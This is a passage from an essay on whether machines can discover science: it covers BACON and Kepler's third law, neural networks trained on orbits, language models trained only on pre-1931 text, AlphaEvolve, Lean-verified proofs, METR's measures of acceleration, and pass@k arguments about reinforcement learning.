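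On 30 incidents of this kind, SHELDON scored 66.7%, compared with 40% for the best rival using the same main language model. This was the largest gain over the baselines that Joshi and colleagues reported, but it amounts to only eight incidents. When they removed the observation space, the score fell to 53.3%, so searching for observations accounts for about half of the gain. The benchmark's designers knew the cause of each failure and had supplied the logs and code needed to find it.

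### Kepler's third law from two columns of numbers

In 1619 Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion, which states that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. For *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon gave 14 students the same kind of data in two unlabelled columns of numbers. The students did not know that the numbers described planets, so they could not recall the law from school.

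Qin and Simon recorded 14 students thinking aloud as they looked for a formula to fit a set of data. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came close. The students mostly tried one formula after another, and the successful ones used rules of thumb similar to those in BACON, a program that Simon and colleagues wrote to find scientific laws.

BACON needs three rules to find Kepler's law. If a quantity has nearly the same value in every row, the program reports it as a law. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. The table shows these rules applied to modern values, with distance from the Sun (D) in multiples of the Earth's distance and period (P) in years.

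| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.000 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P². The result is within 0.3% of 1 for every planet, and the program reports that D³/P² is constant.

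The search is short because the space is tiny. There are only 16 distinct laws in which some power of D times some power of P is constant, with whole-number powers from −3 to 3, because many combinations of powers give the same law. A computer could test them all without any rules of thumb.

The program also needs accurate data, or must tolerate larger errors. Copernicus put Saturn at about 9.17 times the Earth's distance from the sun. With that figure, the last column would show 0.89 for Saturn, and a program that tolerated errors of only a few per cent would reject the law.

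### Whether choosing the columns was the discovery

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that BACON received its data in almost ideal form. Kepler had to sort through a mass of observations and mistaken ideas without being told to compare average distance and period. Chalmers and colleagues doubted that he would have needed thirteen years if somebody had given him those two numbers for each planet.

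In their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987), Pat Langley, Simon and two colleagues had offered other reasons why Kepler took so long, such as the time people need to collect data, sleep and do their daily chores. Qin and Simon then argued from the students' success that people of ordinary ability can rediscover the law through ordinary problem-solving, in conditions rather like Kepler's. But Chalmers and colleagues concluded from the same experiment that the students must have had a much easier task, since they could do in about an hour what had taken Kepler years.

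The history supports part of each argument. Earth-centred astronomy gave little reason to list each planet's distance from the sun. That column became natural only after Copernicus put the sun at the centre in 1543, so choosing the variables was a large part of the discovery, though much of the credit belongs to Copernicus. But Kepler already had both the distances (D) and the periods (P) in 1596, when he proposed a different relation between them in his first book, and he did not find the right one until 1618. The choice of variables therefore cannot explain all of the delay. Kepler still had to decide what kind of formula to look for, whereas BACON's products and ratios lead straight to powers of D and P.

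Later programs can find much more complicated formulas, but researchers often still choose the variables. According to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?*, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark took 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, used them to generate data, and built a program that recovered all 100. Each dataset contained the quantities that the researchers already knew were in the equation. The program solved a harder problem than BACON did, but the test does not answer Chalmers and colleagues' objection.

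### A model that predicts orbits

In Newton's theory, planets follow Kepler's laws because the sun pulls each one with a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like this law. They gave the network far less help than BACON had received.

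They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. The data did not include masses, velocities or forces. They then trained a transformer network with 109 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

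Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by training it further on a new task with only a few examples. Many rules fit a few examples, so the rule a learner settles on shows what it tends to assume. A network that had learned Newton's variables should need few examples to predict forces.

In one test, researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the recorded points on the orbits of our own solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points badly. In a larger test, they trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula. They repeated the symbolic regression on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one formula, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and distance did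 not appear. A simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so one cannot work out the strength of the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and the result was no better.

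A more serious objection is that the network did not need Newton's theory to predict its training data. The main simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse and Kepler's laws were enough to predict it. Newton's theory would have given better predictions only where Kepler's laws fail, as when Jupiter disturbs Saturn's orbit.

Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even when the numbers follow no simple law. The five strange formulas show that the network's force predictions were poor and inconsistent, but not that the network contains five laws of gravity.

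The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that a network of 109 million parameters is about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models, so a larger one might succeed. It adds that Vafa and colleagues tested three large language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by giving them orbital data in the prompt. These models also produced wrong force laws, although their training data certainly included Newton's. That result is evidence about whether the models apply knowledge they already have, rather than whether they can discover a law.

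### How a shorter memory led to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network had no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had reconstructed the order of the intervals only roughly. A network without an accurate map of positions can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

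Liu and colleagues therefore gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, because small errors grew with each predicted step. To reduce this growth, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. It then predicted orbits better than a network trained on symbols, but it still did not learn Newton's law accurately.

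The network finally switched from something like Kepler's method to something like Newton's when it could use fewer past positions. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

The reason is visible in the equation for small steps in time:

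next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given two positions can calculate everything in this equation except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It has to work that out to predict well. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that a general-purpose network can learn physical laws if it has a few simple built-in assumptions. But they chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, and they knew which force to look for inside the network. They also acknowledge that the network did not write down a law. Their data were simpler too, because the sun's pull was the same in every simulated system, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

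Neither network had to invent the idea of force without help. But the two experiments show how much the representation matters, since changing the form of the input and the length of the memory achieved what training on 20 billion symbols had not. They also show that accurate prediction can be a poor guide to which theory is better. The network with the longer memory made smaller errors, so an evaluator that scored only predictions of orbits would have chosen Kepler's theory over Newton's.

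### Language models trained only on old text

Language models trained on modern books cannot provide a clean test of rediscovery, because their training data already contains the answers. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask a model to reconstruct the solution. This makes recall harder, as the missing labels did for Qin and Simon's students, but a model may still recognise the structure of a familiar result. Whoever writes the puzzle also chooses which facts to include.

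A stricter method is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. Several groups have built such models. The largest, according to its developers, is Talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931.

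Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Modern models that turn scanned pages into text sometimes insert recent facts, so Talkie's developers used older methods. They also trained a program to detect text from the wrong period, but some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations still got through. Later knowledge could also have entered during later training, when a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged Talkie's answers.

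To check the cutoff, the developers gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how low a probability it assigned to the wording. This measure, called surprise, rose sharply for events after 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two similar checks on a model called TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. One measures how well the model predicts descriptions of the events, and the other tests its answers to questions about them. The model's predictions began to worsen for events around its cutoff.

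These checks can miss a leak. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on histories that describe events year by year before and after 1840. The model's surprise rose for the later years, as expected. But surprise also rose in other models trained on old text, whether or not that text stopped at 1840, and even in one whose training text included a history used in the test. Rising surprise suggests that a model has read less about a period, but does not show that it has read nothing. A single leaked encyclopaedia article on relativity could ruin a rediscovery test while hardly changing the average surprise over thousands of events.

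The models' answers sound like products of their time. Asked about 2026, Talkie described a Europe with a billion inhabitants and steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days. It also described a second world war as unlikely. TimeCapsuleLLM, a hobby project described in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, and its output is often incoherent.

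As of October 2026, no sound published experiment shows a language model with a historical cutoff producing a major later discovery such as relativity.

Most existing models would be unsuitable for testing whether a machine can rediscover relativity. Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and completed general relativity in 1915. Talkie's training text extends to the end of 1930, so it can include both theories. A model whose training text stops at 1913 could be tested only on general relativity. A fairer target for Talkie would be the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, or nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938.

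If Talkie failed to predict fission, the failure would also be hard to interpret, because the cause might be poor text, or too little of it, rather than a limit on what language models can discover. Talkie's developers found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

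The wording of the question can also help the model. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha points out that scientists of the time could not have written a comprehensible prompt that would have led a model to calculus, evolution or special relativity. If the experimenter asks how the speed of light can be the same for every observer, the prompt already contains one of Einstein's assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* summarises an argument by the AI researcher Tom Zahavy, who concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. He thinks that machines cannot invent an explanation for which no pattern exists in language, and such a prompt would remove the need for that step.

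The evidence available before 1915 also gave little reason to abandon Newton's theory. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than the theory predicted, by about 43 seconds of arc (0.012 degrees) per century. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that changing the power of distance in Newton's law from 2 to about 2.00000016 would account for this. A program that searched only for better force laws could have found Hall's correction and fitted Mercury's orbit very well. Later calculations of the Moon's motion ruled the correction out, but they did not suggest that gravity might be the curvature of space and time.

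## What automated search has newly discovered

Researchers can check the results of a rediscovery experiment against a known answer. A program that looks for new results needs another way to tell good candidates from bad ones, and most of the successes since 2023 have come in fields where a computer can check the candidates.

### Keeping the programs that score best

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was the forerunner of today's systems. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension such that no three lie on a line. A language model repeatedly rewrote a short function, and an ordinary program counted the points that each version produced. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

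AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in 2025, does the same with much longer programs. A person supplies the problem, a starting program, and an evaluator that gives every candidate program a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from those it has kept and puts it in a prompt, together with other good ones and their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
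3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system keeps the program if it did well, so that later prompts can use it.

Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve keeps about the top 10% of candidates and runs for tens of thousands of rounds. The language model stays the same, and its proposals improve because its prompt contains better examples.

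One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49. Kasanmascheff recounts in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found the 48 multiplications indirectly, by improving a program that searched for them.

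A team that included the mathematician Terence Tao later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Dong-A Ilbo, it mostly rediscovered the best known answer and in some cases improved on it. Each problem was to find a bound, a maximum or a minimum, so every answer had a score. Tao then began two papers of his own that built on AlphaEvolve's results.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up one of its own kernels, small programs that repeat the same calculation many times on a chip. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These are Google's own figures, cited in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 survey of public records by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A 23% speed-up saves about 19% of the kernel's running time, so the kernel can have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

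AlphaEvolve can find programs that nobody had imagined, because a programming language can express almost any procedure. But people decide what counts as a better answer before the search begins, and the system cannot switch to a more interesting problem.

Two later systems vary the method. TTT-Discover, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps training the language model on the one problem it is trying to solve. METR reports that the system set records on five optimisation problems using a trivial amount of computing. In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, also from 2026, an AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better.

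In one run, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. If each change had been an independent draw from a fixed distribution, as in Kortum's model, only about seven would have beaten all the earlier ones. The agent probably did better because it started each change from the best program so far. Some of the 20 may also have been kept by luck, since two training runs of the same program rarely score exactly the same.

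### A search that adds its own variables

*Large Discovery Models*, by Yu and colleagues, builds on autoresearch. A language model identifies features of the training program that can vary, such as width or learning rate. A statistical model like the one in Google's cookie experiment then picks the most promising settings to test. When progress stalls, the language model adds or reshapes variables, which people had to do in the cookie experiment.

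The program measured success in bits per byte, where a lower number means the trained model predicts text better. From a starting score of 1.0069, the original autoresearch reached 0.9767 after about 255 runs, while Yu and colleagues' system reached 0.9342. They describe this as a reduction 2.4 times as large. But they also report a longer run without the statistical model that reached about 0.956 after 875 experiments. If that run began from the same score, their system's reduction was only about 1.4 times as large.

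When Yu and colleagues fixed the list of variables at the outset, the search stopped improving at a worse score. This is direct evidence, though from only one kind of task, that a searcher can gain more by widening its representation than by searching harder within the old one.

It is less clear that the added variables were new ideas. The changes the system kept include QK-norm, squared ReLU and the Muon optimiser, which machine-learning researchers had all published between 2020 and 2024. The statistical model had not previously included them, but the language model's training data could have described them. Yu and colleagues' definition of discovery allows for this, since it can include ideas that are new to the system but already known to others.

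Their mathematics divides the shortfall of any tested design into two parts:

best possible − tested = (best possible − best reachable) + (best reachable − tested)

They call the first part the discovery gap, and count a design as reachable if the language model gives it any probability above zero. But a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, so when it writes designs directly, everything it could write is reachable from the start and the discovery gap is zero. Another term of their formula then captures the difficulty, and it grows as good designs become less likely to come up. The gap can shrink only when the language model passes a limited set of variables to another program, as it does in autoresearch.

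Yu and colleagues use the word "discovery" broadly, as their antibody experiment shows. The system designed a stretch of protein 11 amino acids long from an alphabet of 20, which gives 20 to the power 11, or about 205 trillion, possible sequences. They say that this space is fully specified in advance. In their account of a successful run, they still mark "discovery" steps, where the system began to consider other families of sequences within that space. The system performed about as well as AntBO, a program made for antibodies.

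In the third experiment, on drug molecules, the space had no such limit, and the system found new molecular skeletons. It beat ordinary statistical search by 63% on a combined measure of two properties. Software predicted both properties, one of them with a neural network, and nobody made the molecules. There is less reason to trust such predictions the further a search moves from known molecules.

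Yu and colleagues have therefore built a system that expands its search within a large preset space, which is useful and fairly rare. Their results do not show that it formed a concept its language model lacked.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best case for a fixed space of ideas. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols in which every step follows set rules, so all possible proofs can be put in a single list. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, lets a computer check each step.

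Without this check, language models are poor judges of their own proofs. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two passed expert review.

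An automated system can produce a correct proof without solving the intended problem. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved one of the more than 1,000 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a proof checker accepted the proof. But Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) recounts that Erdős had omitted an important assumption in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem. Aristotle had solved the version without that assumption, which is easier and follows from a known theorem.

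Much stronger results followed in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Independent mathematicians checked the proof, and Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* reports that a different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, later reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems used Lean to solve nine other Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years.

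On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified that the statement and the proof were correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. They used several independent checking programs.

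Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge told Claude which approaches to pursue during about six weeks of work, but does not yet understand all the arguments. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that nobody does. The evaluator could therefore accept an idea that no person had fully understood. This supports the search view, because the proof was always among the possible proofs, and a better searcher found it after people had failed for more than 160 years.

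Other results have been only partly checked. One concerns the matrix multiplication exponent ω. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω multiplications. The school method uses n^3, so its exponent is 3. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25, and in November a proof that no method can do better. The Lean version of the November proof covers only calculations without division, as *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out, while OpenAI's paper also allows division. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the best exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result.

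A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found another mismatch, this time between the Lean code and the written proof in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. OpenAI warns that its manuscripts may contain errors, and it withdrew three in October because of a wrong sign, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

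A searcher can change how it represents mathematics while using a fixed language of proof. In Lean, anyone can define a new kind of object and then use it as if it had always been part of the language, so a searcher can introduce concepts without leaving the list of possible proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers that can have more than two dimensions, and presents this as a sign that AI is creating general mathematical tools. That may be right, but mathematicians had studied the geometry of tensors for decades, so the models may have extended an existing framework.

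In a modern case of multiple discovery, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof on 23 November of a 1979 conjecture that some expressions are easy to define with arithmetic but impossible to calculate efficiently. As with Adams and Le Verrier, the coincidence suggests only that the proof had come within reach, since the two companies probably trained their models on much of the same mathematics.

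### Where discovery has sped up

Announcements of this kind leave out the failures, so it is hard to tell how much faster discovery has become. METR instead looked for changes of pace in public records that date from before AI could contribute much. It found that reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply and that mathematics had probably accelerated, but it found no clear change in how fast algorithms improve.

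| Series | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics preprints per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Fastest training of a standard image classifier | 2.59 seconds | about 2 seconds |
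| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 rating points gained a year | no sign of acceleration |

METR urges caution about all of these. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and mistakes probably remain. Preprint counts measure activity, not discovery. Many of the extra vulnerabilities may be minor. Of the 15 in cURL that METR could link to AI, 12 were low severity. Reports of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly, though exploitation can lag behind discovery.

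How quickly a result can be checked cannot fully explain where automated search has made gains. The sharp rise in discovered vulnerabilities fits that explanation, because a researcher can often confirm one quickly by making the program misbehave. But METR saw no clear acceleration in finding better ways to train the image classifier, even though testing a new one takes only seconds.

METR offers four other possible reasons. People may have spent far more on looking for vulnerabilities. Language models may be better at some kinds of problem than others. AI companies may keep their improvements to algorithms secret. Some of the data may be too poor to show a change. METR calls the flat series "somewhat of a puzzle", given how easily TTT-Discover set records.

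A further reason may be that a new vulnerability counts whether or not it is more severe than all earlier ones, while a new training method counts only if it beats the best so far. If attempts are independent draws and researchers make 10,000 instead of 1,000, they should find up to ten times as many vulnerabilities but expect only 2.3 more record-setting methods. The same increase in search could therefore be obvious in the count of vulnerabilities and barely visible in the count of record-setting methods.

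METR's series cannot show what happens when results are hard to check because, as METR notes, progress that can be measured by a single number usually comes from problems whose results are easy to check. A flat series is also a poor guide to what remains undiscovered. METR listed the matrix multiplication exponent among the series without acceleration, since six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024. Two months later, OpenAI claimed in its manuscript to have lowered it by 0.12, about 50 times as much.

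Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed in 2014 that a wide class of variants of the method behind that series of records could never get below about 2.3078. If the new exponent is correct, it must come from outside that class. In that case, researchers had nearly exhausted only one approach, although the series had looked like fishing-out of the whole problem.

### When nobody can check quickly

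Physicists can sometimes test an answer by proof, as mathematicians do. Early in 2026 Andrew Strominger of Harvard brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the force inside atomic nuclei. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that he chose a problem physicists could state clearly but had tried and failed to solve. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger and his colleagues then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up.

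Other research has no proof to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in two cases, using research questions from unpublished machine learning work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both results. Machine learning experiments produce many scores, none of which measures whether the experiment answers the research question. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may prefer answers that resemble their own.

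Sometimes a result is valid but its origin is in doubt. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. A laboratory test can show whether an enzyme works, but not how much of the idea came from the model. If the idea came mostly from the researchers, the case provides little evidence of what a machine can find by itself.

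The sharpest dispute concerns quantum gravity. Physicists describe gravity with Einstein's general relativity and the other forces with quantum mechanics, but combining the two in the standard way gives infinite answers. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) proposes starting from the surfaces formed by paths of light around a region of spacetime, solving Einstein's constraints on those surfaces, and then turning the remaining quantities into quantum ones. He reports a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual expansion gives an infinite one.

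Venkatesa Chandrasekaran is a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, which provided the computing power. He developed the calculations and proofs over several months with GPT-6 Astra, which processed about 400 million tokens. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) quotes him as saying that in such work he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges the answers, while AI agents calculate, try alternatives and revise arguments.

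In his preprint, the theory reproduces the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, including a known correction, and recovers Einstein's equations as an approximation. A wrong theory would probably fail at least one of these tests, but passing them is weaker evidence than it seems, because he knew the answers in advance. String theory and loop quantum gravity, two older approaches, also yield the entropy formula in some cases, and physicists still disagree about both.

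Critics say that the preprint leaves out the hard part. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), one objection is that it assumes the laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates, as any quantum theory of gravity must, without proving that a consistent theory with this symmetry exists. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London, who defends a rival theory, wrote that the work does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity, as Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports. He asked Claude to review the preprint, and it listed more than ten problems, which still need to be checked.

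The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri pointed out that the preprint contains material that would once have taken years to produce. The machine has therefore made candidate theories much faster to produce, but no easier to judge. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Lean could be used to check that month's mathematical results, but not this one. Experts will have to read the preprint. Even if they find no mistake, the theory still covers only empty space and so far makes no measurable predictions.

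## How searching text differs from searching for ideas

One argument for a fixed space of ideas comes from language models. Every scientific paper is a string of tokens, or word pieces. At each step the model gives every token some probability, so it gives every possible string some probability. The model's token space therefore already contains every paper anyone will ever write, and a fast enough machine only has to find the good ones.

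A text of 10,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can be any of 10^50,000 strings. A language model assigns ordinary prose a far higher probability than gibberish. Suppose a particular paper averages 3 bits per token, meaning that each token halves the paper's probability three times on average. (If all tokens were equally likely, the figure would be 16.6 bits.) The model will then write exactly that paper with a probability of 1 in 2^30,000, or about 10^-9,031. A computer writing a billion billion papers a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^36 by now.

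By the same argument, a program that picks tokens at random also contains every discovery. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random picks would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts.

In practice, the premise that a language model can produce any text is often false. Many people run models with a setting that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, for example those that together make up 95% of the probability. The model then can't produce a paper that needs an excluded token at any point.

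### Why a list of strings is not a list of ideas

A probability of 10 to the power minus 9,031 doesn't show that a model could never write the paper. Any paper of that length that averages 3 bits per token has about the same probability, and a model can easily write one, just as anyone who shuffles a pack of cards produces an order that was extremely unlikely beforehand. The chance that a model expresses the idea is the total probability of all the texts that express it. If the paper has 1,000 places where either of two words would do, it has about 10 to the power 301 versions.

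Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the versions of a proof, but we can make a rougher estimate by counting only the unusual choices. If a proof needs five steps that the model would each take 1% of the time, and the rest is routine, the model will find the proof about once in 10 billion attempts. That is still far more often than it would produce one exact string.

The same string can also mean different things to different readers. A page of the letters A, C, G and T would have looked like noise to a biologist in 1900, but a biologist today may recognise a gene. The list of strings already contained that page in 1900, but biologists lacked the knowledge to read it.

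Similarity in wording is a poor guide to similarity in content. "The drug is effective" and "the drug is ineffective" differ by two letters, while a proof in Lean and the same proof in English have hardly any text in common. Testing one string therefore reveals very little about others with similar wording. A trained model avoids much of this problem by arranging texts partly by meaning, but it learned that arrangement from what people had already written.

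The probability a model assigns to a sentence measures how well the sentence fits the training text, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. A model trained on medical journals from the 1970s would probably have assigned a much higher probability to "acid causes stomach ulcers" than to "bacteria cause stomach ulcers", even though the bacterial explanation was right.

Searching text also cannot establish the result of an experiment. A list of all possible papers includes one reporting that a drug cures 40% of patients, one reporting that it cures 41%, and one reporting that it kills every patient. Somebody has to run the trial to find out which paper is true.

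These objections show that the token space gives little support to the claim that the space of ideas is fixed. They do not show that Hempel was right to suppose that a fixed vocabulary prevents new ideas, because people can define new concepts in old words. A group, one of the central concepts of modern algebra, is a set with a way of combining any two members that obeys a few rules. A mathematician in 1700 could have followed this definition, but nobody wrote it down until the nineteenth century because earlier mathematicians had no reason to put those words together.

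### How many attempts it takes

Researchers measure what a model can reach by letting it try repeatedly. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 samples on average. A run of 10,000 samples will contain at least one solution 63% of the time, and a run of 46,000 will contain one 99% of the time. Problems that look impossible after ten attempts may therefore be solvable with many more.

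The solution helps only if an evaluator can pick it out, and the rarer the solution, the better the evaluator must be. If a run of 10,000 samples contains one correct solution, an evaluator that accepts every correct solution and one in 1,000 wrong ones will accept the correct solution along with about ten wrong ones. A proof checker hardly ever makes such mistakes, but a referee of research proposals probably makes many.

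An evaluator that can judge partial solutions saves far more work. In the example of the proof with five unusual steps, a searcher who can check only the finished proof needs about 10 billion attempts. If the searcher can confirm each step before trying the next, each step takes about 100 attempts, and the whole proof takes about 500.

### Whether training adds abilities

Most language models that reason at length have gone through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. If training adds no new abilities, the trained model is limited to those of the base model, which is the model before this training.

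Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained models were much better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows how one model with 7 billion parameters performed on a set of hard mathematics problems as training went on.

| Training steps | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved within 256 attempts |
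|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another trained model, given enough attempts, solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models.

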